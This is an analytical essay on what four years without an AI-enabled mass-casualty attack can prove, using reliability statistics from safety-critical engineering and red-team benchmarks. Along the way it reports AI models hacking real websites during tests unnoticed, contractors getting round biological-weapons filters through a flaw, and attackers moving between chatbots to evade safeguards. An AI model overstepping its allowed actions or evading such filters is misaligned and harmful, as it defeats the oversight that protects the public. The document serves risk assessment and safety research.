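Engineers who assess nuclear protection systems, aircraft software and self-driving cars have the same problem, because the failures they worry about should never occur during testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) argues against asking an assessor for a complete prior. An expert may have good grounds for being 80% confident that a failure rate is below some level, but not for specifying the exact shape of the prior distribution, and with zero failures the conclusion depends heavily on that shape.

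Their solution is conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, and a calculation finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) worked out the simplest version, in which the assessor states only the probability P that the failure rate is zero. That makes sense for a small program, which might have no faults and therefore never fail. Now suppose someone is 90% sure that AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks effectively cannot happen, and has no view about the rate if they can. After four years without an attack, the method can calculate the highest probability of one in the fifth year that is consistent with that belief.

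The remaining 10% could be spread over the possible rates in any way. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that the most pessimistic arrangement puts all of it on a single rate λ. The chance of a quiet fifth year is then

[P + (1 − P) × e^(−5λ)] / [P + (1 − P) × e^(−4λ)]

The numerator is the chance of five quiet years in a row, and the denominator is the chance of the four quiet years that have already happened. The remaining step is to try different values of λ to find the one that makes this fraction smallest.

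| Rate, if attacks can happen | Weight left on this rate after four quiet years | Chance of an attack in a year at this rate | Overall chance of an attack in the fifth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 a year | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 0.05 a year | 8.3% | 4.9% | 0.41% |
| 0.23 a year | 4.2% | 20.5% | 0.87% |
| 1 a year | 0.2% | 63% | 0.13% |

The worst case is a rate near 0.23 attacks a year. A very low rate would make an attack unlikely in any one year, while a very high rate would almost certainly have produced one in the first four years. In that worst case, the person should put the chance of an attack in the fifth year at 0.87%, so they can claim at least a 99.1% chance of a quiet year, whatever the truth about the other 10%.

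The method also shows why pessimistic assumptions can be misleading. Suppose the assessor had filled the gap by treating every annual probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely if attacks can happen. Before any data, this implies an average risk of 50% a year in that case, which seems very cautious. But after four years without an attack, it gives a risk of only 0.36% for the fifth year, less than half the true worst case, because those years rule out the high rates and the prior put little weight on the middling ones. Strigini and Povyakalo call this kind of conservatism "deceptive". Winkler and colleagues noticed much the same danger but responded by stating a fuller prior, whereas Strigini and Povyakalo state less and assume the worst about the rest.

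Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a worst case is conservative only for one particular claim. The worst rate is 0.23 for the fifth year alone but about 0.09 for the next twenty years, so an analyst who reused 0.23 for the longer period would understate the danger. The worst case is also unrealistic, because nobody believes that the rate is exactly zero or exactly 0.23. Salako and Muhammad also report that small departures from the assumption of independent failures can change the conservative results significantly, which matters if one attack inspires others.

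The rate of attacks is also probably not exactly zero, because people could carry out such attacks before chatbots existed, and someone able to do so without a chatbot might use one anyway. The engineers allow for this by replacing "zero" with "below some very low level". After four years without an attack, someone who began 90% sure that the rate is at most 0.003 a year can claim a 98.8% chance that the fifth year will also pass without one. More years without an attack cannot raise that figure above 99.7%, because the calculation always allows for a rate of 0.003. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* has a formula that turns the same belief, with no other opinion about the rate, into a range for the mean rate. After four years without an attack, the range is zero to about 0.013 a year.

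### Where the 90% could come from

The guarantee depends on the assessor's initial 90% confidence that attacks cannot happen. If that confidence is 50% instead, the guaranteed chance of a fifth year without an attack falls from 99.1% to 94%. The assessor would have to start out about 96% sure to bring the worst-case risk of an attack that year down to 0.3%.

For software, such confidence can come from mathematical proofs, or from a company's similar earlier programs that have run for years without failing, but it can still be badly wrong. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites the first Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket, and early Space Shuttle software that had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, by the same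 researchers, adds the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant.

High confidence is harder to justify for AI. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of an argument that an AI system lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold, so 95% confidence in its conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each component. By the same arithmetic, 90% confidence in each would give only 48% overall. Barrett and colleagues note that several independent arguments for the same claim might justify more confidence, but they expect high confidence to be even harder to reach for a complete safety case. An argument that AI-enabled attacks are practically impossible would also need premises about people's motives, which no test of a model can establish.

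### Confidence bootstrapping

Even a modest prior can justify a limited deployment. A company that is fairly sure a new system is safe can run a few copies for a short time, and if nothing goes wrong, that experience supports a somewhat larger deployment. Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping". Their "confidence horizon" is the amount of future operation for which the chance of no accident, given the evidence so far, stays above a chosen level.

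The horizon grows in proportion to the experience so far without an attack. The table applies the results to four years without an attack, assuming constant use. Each entry is the prior confidence an assessor needs that the attack rate is zero.

| Further period without an attack | For a 90% chance | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 4 years | 67% | 82% | 96% |
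| 20 years | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 400 years | 89% | 95% | 99% |

A record without attacks adds almost no confidence about a period much longer than the record, so the assessor must start with nearly as much confidence as they finally claim. The record adds a great deal of confidence about the next few months. Someone who was only 50% sure at the start can claim a 95% chance of ten more months without an attack.

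Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, think aircraft certification already works this way, although regulators don't describe it in those terms. The rules require that no catastrophic failure be expected in the whole life of an aircraft type, which may mean 100 million to a billion flights. Flight tests before certification might supply a thousand. That is far too few to support confidence in the type's whole life, but it may be enough for the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying. Safe flights in those months then support confidence in the next six, with a larger fleet. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers whether they found this account plausible and which prior probabilities they would defend, so in 2014 it was still a hypothesis about what regulators do.

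Growth in use shortens the horizon in calendar time because a larger fleet uses up the permitted amount of operation faster. With 92% prior confidence and a required 95% chance of no accident, four accident-free years at constant use support twenty more. If use has grown linearly from zero and continues to do so, they support 5.8 more years. If use has doubled every year and continues to double, they support about 2.5. Bishop and colleagues suggest slowing growth whenever the horizon becomes too short, which gives a company or regulator a rule for widening access to a new system in stages.

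The argument fails after a single accident, because the accident shows that the rate isn't zero, and the worst case among the nonzero rates then becomes very bad. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this a merit because it matches what people do when an aircraft has a failure it was supposed to be immune to. They ground it until they understand what went wrong. That response works less well for AI models that anyone can download, since nobody can recall the copies.

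Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, rejects bootstrapping by experience alone. Koopman's *SCSC Talk* (2022) argues that it exposes other road users to undue risk, even when a company starts from the belief that its system is "probably perfect" or releases updates in phases. The slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), conclude that such schemes "won't work the way you hope they will". The first stage is the weak point because there is no experience yet and the case for safety relies entirely on the prior. If the prior was too optimistic, the public finds out through an accident. Koopman would rather extend deployment as the whole safety argument gets stronger, not just as accident-free miles accumulate. Bishop and colleagues also want testing and verification to continue during operation, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis, but Koopman is right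 that a correct formula doesn't protect the people exposed during the first stage.

### The need for an unchanged system

The calculation assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. A driverless crane in a factory may nearly meet this assumption for years, but Bishop and colleagues say that for passenger cars with frequent software updates, the simple model holds only for short periods between upgrades.

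Old evidence can remain useful after conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers what a self-driving car's clean record in winter shows about its safety in summer. In the paper's example, which assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, a thousand winter scenarios without a failure are worth about 120 summer ones. More winter driving soon stops helping, because it doesn't resolve the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable. The paper assumes the car stays the same and leaves changes to the system for later research.

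The AI models in public use change every few months, and so do the ways people use them. To count the years without an attack under earlier models as evidence that a new model is safe, an assessor needs reason to believe the new model is no more dangerous than they were. Better safeguards might provide some. But the new model is usually more capable too, and people who worry about AI-enabled attacks expect more capable models to help attackers more. They would reject that assumption, and without it the years before a new model's release can't be counted in its favor.

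## What counts as exposure and what the record may miss

Exposure is the amount of time or activity in which an attack could have happened and entered the count. It can be measured in years, services, users or conversations. The record covers only four years, but several chatbots were open to the public for much of that time, and a great many people had billions of conversations with them. No AI-enabled attack with more than 50 casualties is known to have occurred in that period. Counting conversations instead of years makes this evidence look much stronger, but it does not lower the upper bound on attacks per year.

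### Services, users and conversations

Suppose that five AI services have each been in public use for all four years. Together they have 20 deployment-years, where one deployment-year is one service in use for one year. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/20, or 0.15 attacks per deployment-year. This is a fifth of 0.75 because it is the bound for one service rather than all five. The five services add five deployment-years every calendar year, so their combined bound is still 5 × 0.15, or 0.75 attacks a year.

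Counting exposure in user-years lowers the bound per user but doesn't change the bound on total attacks. A billion people using AI for four years make 4 billion user-years, which gives a bound of 0.75 attacks per billion user-years. A company could then say, at 95% confidence, that fewer than one user in a billion carries out an attack in a given year. But at the upper bound, a billion users would still carry out 0.75 attacks a year on average. In general, N units observed for T years give a bound of 3/(NT) per unit per year, and multiplying by N gives 3/T for all units together.

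The number of users, N, cancels only if it stayed the same throughout. If it grew steadily from zero to a billion, the four years contain only 2 billion user-years. The bound is then 1.5 attacks per billion user-years, or 1.5 a year at the present number of users, so switching from calendar years to user-years raises the bound here. User-years are the right unit if attacks rise in proportion to users, and calendar years are right if the number of users makes no difference. The truth is probably in between, because most new users would never hurt anyone.

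Engineers who test self-driving cars also have to decide what counts as one trial. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a monitoring program that checks the car's planned moves and either allows them or intervenes. They count each decision by the monitor as one trial, not each camera or laser sensor reading. A single decision may use many readings, so counting readings would inflate the number of trials without testing the monitor any further. Counting chat messages would inflate the number in the same way, so for this purpose the hundreds of queries that the school attacker in Finland sent to ChatGPT make up one trial.

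Exposure can be counted in attempts, where one attempt is a person or group that sets out to kill many people and asks an AI system for help. If there had been 20 attempts in four years and all had failed, the upper bound on the chance of success would be about 14% per attempt. At five attempts a year, that comes to about 0.7 attacks a year, about the same bound as counting four years without an attack. A count of attempts would still be valuable because it would show whether the absence of attacks comes from a lack of attackers or from their failures.

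Nobody outside the AI companies has such a count. In September 2026, Anthropic said that no company had yet publicly shared evidence of potential misuse of its own platform for developing biological weapons (Zimmermann, 2026, *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons*). Until then, the public record would have looked the same whether companies had seen no attempts or had seen some and not disclosed them. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a selection of cases from December 2025 to August 2026, so it can't be used as a total.

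Even a full list of blocked efforts would be hard to interpret. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI that could have supported biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped the misuse it found. Salako and Muhammad point out that when a car's monitor brakes and no accident follows, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Engineers have to simulate what the car would have done, using data recorded before the intervention. This is difficult even for a car, whose speed and distance from other vehicles are recorded, and no comparable simulation can show what a banned user would have done next.

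### When pooling helps

Pooling strengthens the evidence when the question is about a single unit and the units are alike. Suppose 100 identical self-driving cars each cover 10,000 miles in a year without a serious crash. Together they cover a million miles, so the bound is 3 crashes per million miles. For one car driven 10,000 miles a year, that is 0.03 crashes a year, a hundred times lower than the bound of 3 from that car's record alone. (Real road tests need far more miles, because serious crashes are rare even with human drivers.) Pooling doesn't help the company that runs the whole fleet predict how many crashes to expect next year, because its bound is 3 with or without pooling.

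Forecasting AI-enabled attacks worldwide is like the company's question, while forecasting them for a single country is closer to the car owner's. A country with 1% of the world's population could use 1% of the global bound, or 0.0075 attacks a year, instead of the 0.75 that its own four years would give, but only if attacks were equally likely everywhere. They are not, and 0.0075 would be far too low for northeast Nigeria.

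Even for cars, trials can be pooled only under strict conditions. The model that Salako and Muhammad use requires independent trials from a stable pattern of use. In their example, a trial counts only if it comes from one narrow set of conditions, such as city driving by day on a dry road, within a set range of speeds and with one version of the software. They admit that successive decisions on a real journey affect one another, so independence is at best approximate.

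AI services are much less independent because they share the same potential attackers. Someone refused by one chatbot can try another, and a prompt that gets past one company's safeguards may also get past another's. If any of the five services would be good enough and an attacker uses whichever one answers, closing four of them would prevent hardly any attacks. The bound on what the remaining service could enable by itself would be 0.75 attacks a year, not 0.15. A company therefore can't use 0.15 to show that its product is safe unless it has reason to think that its users would not have gone to other services and that their users would not have come to it.

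The services also differ, even within one company. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6, which had real-time filters for dangerous requests, and the older Claude Sonnet 4, which had less extensive protections and noticeably weaker abilities in biology and chemistry. Both were widely used, but a year of use of each can't be counted as two years of the same test.

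### Conversations without biological-weapons filters

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed a mistake that amounts to an accidental experiment. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and converse with the models. Around 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations for review.

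Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message a person had sent in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations on topics with both peaceful and harmful uses.

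Dividing 3 by 133 million gives an upper bound of one clearly concerning exchange in 44 million. Even within this low bound, a service that handled a billion exchanges a day could have about 23 concerning ones daily. The bound covers only misuse that the review would have caught. Nobody knows how many concerning exchanges lead to one attack, so this bound can't be converted into a bound on attacks.

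The number of people is more informative than the number of exchanges. If all 50,000 people had access for the full eleven months, the total exposure was about 46,000 person-years, and the upper bound is 65 attackers per million people a year. Righetti's central estimate of the share of science graduates who would try to start an epidemic was about 2,000 times lower, at 0.03 per million a year. At that rate, the chance that even one of the 50,000 would have tried was about 1 in 700, so the review was almost certain to find nothing, whether or not the missing filters would have mattered to a real attacker.

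The review may also have missed harmful transcripts. By the rule of three, finding all 30 transcripts harmless is still consistent with up to about 10% of the red-teaming transcripts being harmful. The Next Web reports that, according to Anthropic, a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the contractors before April 2026, most easily as a red-teamer. That person's requests for help with a pathogen would have looked like part of the job.

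Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, but it thinks the discovery makes "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that this should be the main worry and adds that such mistakes often last a long time and affect a very large amount of use. Anthropic published its February assessment while the gap was still open and has since raised its estimate of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". No attack had happened in the meantime, so the change came entirely from learning that its understanding of its own safeguards had been incomplete.

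### The start date

The bound also depends on the start date. The earliest reasonable date is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which gives four years and a bound of 0.75 attacks a year. Covering only the period with stronger biological safeguards means starting in May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with them. That leaves about a year and a half and a bound of about 1.9 a year. For those filters to cover the contractors too, the period would have to start in April 2026, which gives about eight months and a bound of 4.5 a year. Even that start date is imperfect, because a few contractors had by then exploited a flaw that gave them unauthorized access to Anthropic's models. According to The Next Web, this included about two weeks of access to the more capable Mythos Preview without the blocking filters.

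An early start date makes the record look more reassuring, but a year counts as exposure only if someone could have used AI to help plan an attack. With a start date of 1900, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.024 attacks a year, even though chatbots didn't exist for most of that period. The same objection applies, less strongly, to including 2023 if the worry is about help that only later models can give. An analyst who instead restarts the count with every new model will never have more than a few months of record, so the upper bound will always be alarmingly high.

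The count should start in November 2022 if the question is whether chatbots have led to frequent mass-casualty attacks since they became popular. May 2025 is a natural choice for judging the safeguards, but the global count since then is a poor test of them because Anthropic's filters cover only Anthropic's models. An attacker could have used another company's chatbot or a downloaded one.

### Attacks missing from the count

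The Poisson model's assumptions can fail in several ways, each with a simple correction that the table applies to four years without an attack.

| What goes wrong | Upper bound | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3/T | T = 4 years | 0.75 a year |
| People recognize only a share q of attacks | 3/(qT) | q = 50% | 1.5 a year |
| Recognition takes d years | 3/(T − d) | d = 1.5 years | 1.2 a year |
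| Attacks come in clusters of m | 3m/T | m = 2 | 1.5 a year |
| The rate doubles every year | 3 × 0.693/(1 − 2^(−T)) | T = 4 years | 2.2 a year now |

If half of all AI-enabled attacks are recognized as AI-enabled, the true rate is twice the recognized rate. The record puts an upper bound of 0.75 a year on recognized attacks, so the upper bound on all AI-enabled attacks is 1.5 a year.

The share of AI-enabled attacks that are identified as such depends on the kind of attack. An attack with more than 50 casualties will nearly always make the news, but the AI system's part in it may not. Police who seize a lone attacker's phone have a good chance of finding the conversations. If the attacker ran a downloaded model on a computer that no longer exists, neither the police nor any company has a record of them. For a Boko Haram raid, the share may be close to zero. At a share of 10%, the upper bound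 is 7.5 attacks a year. At zero, the formula gives no upper bound, because the count would be zero however many attacks occurred.

The share is lower still if an attack counts only when there is public evidence that the AI's help made a difference. In their work on cars, Salako and Muhammad find that records of whether the software failed, but not how, can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. The public record of attacks is similarly coarse. It often includes the fact that the attacker used a chatbot, but rarely what the answers contributed.

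A count of zero attacks may be incomplete, because even AI companies, which have much better records than the public, overlook incidents. According to thezvi, Anthropic did not notice that its models had hacked real websites on three occasions during tests until a large review prompted by events at OpenAI. The Office of Rep. Casar in the US Congress sent a follow-up letter about the 141,006 test runs in that review, asking whether the company could now say that these three incidents were the only ones.

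Discovering AI's role in an attack late is a milder problem than never discovering it. If it takes 18 months to establish that AI helped with an attack, the record from November 2022 to December 2026 is complete only up to the middle of 2025. The remaining two and a half years give an upper bound of 1.2 attacks a year. In the Red Fort case, investigators publicized the allegation about ChatGPT six months after the bombing. A typical delay of six months would raise the bound only to 0.86 attacks a year.

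If attacks came in pairs because one inspired another, the rule of three would apply to the number of pairs, and an upper bound of 0.75 pairs a year would mean an upper bound of 1.5 attacks a year.

### A growing rate

The correction for growth is the largest in the table. If the rate of attacks doubles every year, it was a sixteenth of its present level in late 2022, so a year without attacks then is weak evidence about the present rate. Measured in years at today's rate, the four years count as 0.72, 0.36, 0.18 and 0.09, starting with the most recent. They add up to about 1.35, which gives an upper bound of 3/1.35, or about 2.2 attacks a year.

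A longer record would hardly help. If the rate has been doubling, adding earlier years can never bring total exposure above 1.44 years at today's rate, so the bound on the current rate can't fall below about 2.1 a year. Twenty years without an observed attack would limit the rate in the twentieth year about as tightly as four years limit the rate now. Most people would have stopped assuming that the rate was doubling long before then.

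Suppose instead that safeguards have improved faster than the models' abilities and the rate has halved every year. The earlier years were then more dangerous than the present, so the absence of attacks in them is stronger evidence. The whole record counts as about 22 years at today's rate, and the bound falls to 0.14 a year. A record with no events can't show whether the rate has been rising or falling, so choosing between 2.2 and 0.14 requires other evidence about whether capabilities or safeguards have improved faster.

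These corrections can't be multiplied together. If recognition takes 18 months and the rate doubles every year, the delay hides the period in which most attacks would have happened. Of the 1.35 years, 0.93 come from the last 18 months, which leaves 0.42. If people also recognize only half of all attacks, the record is equivalent to 0.21 years at today's rate, and the bound is 14 attacks a year. Multiplying the separate corrections would have given about 7.

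Under these pessimistic assumptions, we can infer almost nothing about the current rate from the absence of recognized attacks. At least for bombings and shootings, an analyst could get a better upper bound on the number of hidden attacks by listing every known attack with more than 50 casualties since 2022, whatever its cause. The number of AI-enabled attacks could not exceed the number on that list. This wouldn't work as well for a released pathogen, because people might mistake the outbreak for a natural one.

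For rare catastrophes, these corrections remove most of the little evidence there was. Someone who initially gave equal odds to annual risks of 0.3% and 1.5% would, after four years without an attack, assign a 48.8% probability to the higher risk, assuming complete records and uniform exposure. If those four years count as only 0.21 years of exposure, the probability is 49.9%.

### Catastrophes that leave no observers

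A catastrophe that killed everyone would also be missing from the record, because nobody would be left to write it down. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) warn in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that for this reason the long survival of life on Earth does not show that planet-destroying events are rare. Even if such events typically struck every 10,000 years, the only people able to consider the question would be on planets that had been extraordinarily lucky. This bias, which arises because some outcomes leave no observers, is called an observer selection effect.

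Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, gives a formula for the size of the bias. Let P be the probability that a catastrophe struck in some past period, and Q the probability that humanity would survive it. For people who exist today, the probability that it struck is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković's example is a volcanic eruption somewhat larger than the one at Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, with a 50% chance of happening (P) and a 10% chance that humanity survives it (Q). The formula gives 9.1%, so people who judged the danger from their own past would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches zero, that factor grows without limit. If Q is exactly zero, anyone alive to check will find an empty record whatever the event's true rate, so the rule of three does not apply.

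Some methods avoid this problem, but they don't help with AI. One is to look at objects whose destruction would have left people alive to notice. Tegmark and Bostrom point out that none of the other planets in the solar system has collapsed into a black hole, and the intact Moon in the collider dispute is evidence of the same kind. Tegmark and Bostrom also use when the Earth formed. If cosmic catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that a planet like ours faces at most about one such catastrophe per billion years. They say this limit doesn't in general cover disasters caused by humans, including extinction through engineered microorganisms.

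For AI-enabled attacks in general, the effect is negligible, because nearly all of them would leave many survivors to record them. When Q is 100%, the formula returns P, and there is no bias. Suppose an epidemic had a 5.8% chance of striking in the past four years, which is what an annual risk of 1.5% implies, and humanity had a 99% chance of surviving it. Such an epidemic would be far deadlier than those in the experts' survey, yet survivors who relied on the record would underestimate its probability by only about 1% of the true value.

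## How many years of silence would rule out a given risk

Four years without an AI-enabled mass-casualty attack rule out a rate of one attack a year, but not the much lower rates that worry most forecasters of catastrophe. Turning the rule of three around gives the length of silence that would. If T silent years put the 95% upper bound at 3/T, then ruling out a rate λ takes about

T = 3/λ

silent years. For a rate of 1.5% a year, that is 3/0.015, or 200 years.

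| Rate to rule out | Silent years needed | Year reached, counting from late 2022 | Estimates near this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 30 | 2052 | Lugar's summary of the 2005 survey; the top of Righetti's range for lone attackers with AI help |
| 1.5% | 200 | 2222 | Median expert in the survey by Williams and colleagues, if AI matches top virologists |
| 1% | 300 | 2322 | Righetti's central estimate for lone attackers with AI help |
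| 0.3% | 1,000 | 3022 | Median expert in the survey by Williams and colleagues, before any such assumption about AI |
| 0.15% | 2,000 | 4022 | Righetti's central estimate for lone attackers without AI help |

These estimates concern different events. The survey had a higher death threshold than Righetti's model and was not limited to lone attackers. The risk in the last row doesn't depend on chatbots, so an analyst could start counting years without an event decades before 2022. Even with fifty extra years counted, more than 1,900 would still be needed to rule out that risk.

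Only the top row fits within a human lifetime, and it is close to a forecast that the years without an attack have nearly ruled out. The Lugar survey put the risk of some attack with weapons of mass destruction within five years at 50%. That implies a rate of about 0.14 a year, which would take about 22 years without an attack to rule out. At that rate, the chance of no attack in the 19 years from the survey to 2024 was about 7%.

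The other rows assume that the attack rate stays constant for centuries, but AI systems in 2222 are unlikely to resemble today's. The 200-year figure is therefore useful mainly for showing how little can be inferred from four years without an attack.

### The chance of seeing an attack in time

Power is the probability that a test detects a risk if the risk is real. If the true rate is 1.5% a year and the test is to watch for an attack, its power is the chance of at least one attack in T years, which is 1 − e^(−0.015T).

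| Years of watching | Chance of at least one attack at 1.5% a year | The same at 0.3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 1% |
| 10 | 14% | 3% |
| 46 | 50% | 13% |
| 107 | 80% | 27% |
| 200 | 95% | 45% |

After ten years, a risk of this size would still have an 86% chance of having produced no attacks. Researchers commonly design experiments to have at least 80% power, which would take 107 years here. The bottom row gives 200 years, as the first table does, because a record with no attacks rules out a rate at the 95% level only once it is long enough that the rate would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one attack.

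A second difficulty, shown in the right-hand column, is that even a rate of only 0.3% gives a 27% chance of at least one attack in 107 years, so an analyst who concluded from the first attack that the rate was 1.5% would often be wrong. To keep the chance of that error below 5% with 80% power, the analyst would have to watch for about 370 years and conclude that the rate was 1.5% only after at least four attacks. (Accepting a 5.6% chance of error would reduce this to three attacks and 285 years.) If the rate really was 1.5% and the events were the epidemics in the experts' survey, each with more than 100,000 deaths, five or six would happen on average during the 370 years.

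Waiting for enough years without an attack to distinguish the two rates is no quicker. T years without an attack favor an annual rate of 0.3% over 1.5% by a likelihood ratio of e^(0.012T), where 0.012 is the difference between the two rates. Reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 takes about 250 years. Even if the lower rate is the true one, the chance of going 250 years without an attack is only 47%, so this test would fail more often than not.

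### One attack compared with a long silence

Four years without an attack divide the odds that the annual risk is 1.5% rather than 0.3% by only 1.05. Exactly one attack in four years would multiply those odds by about 4.8, slightly less than the fivefold difference between the two rates because the rest of the period had no attacks.

| Length of record | Effect of no attack on the odds of 1.5% over 0.3% | Effect of exactly one attack |
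|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Divides them by 1.05 | Multiplies them by 4.8 |
| 20 years | Divides them by 1.3 | Multiplies them by 3.9 |
| 67 years | Divides them by 2.2 | Multiplies them by 2.2 |
| 134 years | Divides them by 5 | Leaves them unchanged |
| 250 years | Divides them by 20 | Divides them by 4 |

If the attack came within the first four years, it would take another 130 years without an attack to return the odds to their starting value. A single attack in 250 years would be evidence for the lower rate, because a rate of 1.5% a year would produce nearly four on average.

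Before the data come in, the rare large shift from an attack and the nearly certain small shift from silence balance out, so this asymmetry is no reason to discount silence or overreact to an attack. Still, anyone who starts with a definite opinion about these two rates should expect to hold nearly the same opinion for decades and then, perhaps, to change it in a day. The factor of 4.8 also assumes that everyone agrees the attack belongs in the count.

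### Kaur's evidential ceiling

Bandana Kaur worked out a general version of this comparison in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* for safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of harmful requests ("prompts") that testers give an AI model to see how often it complies. The "evidential ceiling" of a test is the largest factor by which one result can change the odds that a model is dangerous rather than acceptable, given a limit on how much testing can be done.

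Let p be the share of prompts on which the dangerous model does something harmful, and let the acceptable model's share be a fraction r of that. If testers want a clean result to multiply the odds of "dangerous" by τ or less, the number of prompts they need is approximately

n = −ln(τ) / [p × (1 − r)]

Suppose a dangerous model fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one fails on 1 in 2,000. Cutting the odds that the model being tested is the dangerous one to a tenth of their earlier value takes about 4,600 prompts with no failures. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts, and a clean result on it cuts the odds only to 77%. If both failure rates are ten times lower, the same tenfold reduction takes about 46,000 prompts.

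The same formula works for attacks if we count years instead of prompts. With p = 0.015, r = 0.2 and τ = 1/20, it gives the 250 years without an attack calculated above.

Kaur also finds the rate at which a clean record and a single failure carry equal evidence:

p = ln(1/r) / [2n × (1 − r)]

For 520 prompts and a halved rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than one failure if the dangerous model fails on more than about 1 prompt in 750. If it fails on 1% of prompts, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If it fails on 1 prompt in 10,000, one failure carries about 26 times as much evidence as a clean result.

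Suppose an analyst is comparing two attack rates that differ by a factor of five. Four years without an attack would provide as much evidence as one attack if the rates were around 0.25 attacks a year. If the risk were 1.5% a year, it would take 67 years without an attack to provide that much evidence.

Kaur proves that testers can't raise the ceiling by rescoring or regrouping the results they already have. Recounting four years without an attack as billions of conversations doesn't raise it either.

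Kaur derived the results for prompts, so some of them apply less easily to attacks. The formulas treat each prompt as an approximately independent trial, but many benchmark prompts are variants of one another. With 25 prompts to a family and a modest correlation within each family, 1,000 prompts provide only about as much information as 290 independent ones. Attacks that inspire one another would similarly reduce the effective number of trials. Kaur also acknowledges that the harm rates are assumptions, and the mathematics is largely the rule of three.

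The biggest difference is that a company can enlarge its sample by writing more prompts, while years of observation accumulate only as time passes. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as a feasible maximum. At that size, a test with no failures can still halve the odds that the model fails on about 1 prompt in 70,000.

A laboratory can also choose a better test. Kaur gives the example of skilled testers who would break a dangerous model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If they try once and fail, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Achieving the same reduction with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. Kaur uses this example to argue against critics who call safety testing nearly worthless. The argument is persuasive where someone can measure both percentages, but few companies publish how often their testers succeed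 against a model known to be dangerous.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced the same limit decades earlier. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how anyone could check, before a critical computer went into service, that it was as reliable as regulators and customers required. A processor for urban trains, for example, had to fail less than once in a trillion hours.

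Watching it run is hopeless. Someone who begins with no opinion about a program and sees it run for a certain time without failing should give it an even chance of running as long again. Even odds of lasting a billion hours therefore require a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years on one machine. (Their calculation uses a uniform prior, which for attacks gives even odds of four more silent years.)

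Finding and fixing faults during testing gives diminishing returns. After 40 repairs to one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures. After 130 repairs, the ratio was 70. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving rarer ones that take longer to find. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

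Regulators mostly set rules for how to write the software instead of waiting. The standard for aircraft software gave guidelines on good practice and documentation but set no numerical target for errors. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that the available methods of predicting reliability "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini thought this evaded the problem, because the regulators still wanted a very low failure rate but no longer asked for proof of it.

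They had more sympathy for designs that don't need such reliable software. Under guidelines for the British nuclear industry, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from a separate safety system.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) revisited the argument and found it still valid. Cheap computing had made it possible to simulate far more hours of operation, but the main doubt then became whether the simulation was right. The paper also objected to two uses of the original work. Some engineers cited it for a fixed limit on what testing can show, although the limit depends on how much testing a project can pay for. Others cited it to defend certification without numbers. According to the paper, there was still little hard evidence after twenty years of how well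 the recommended practices worked.

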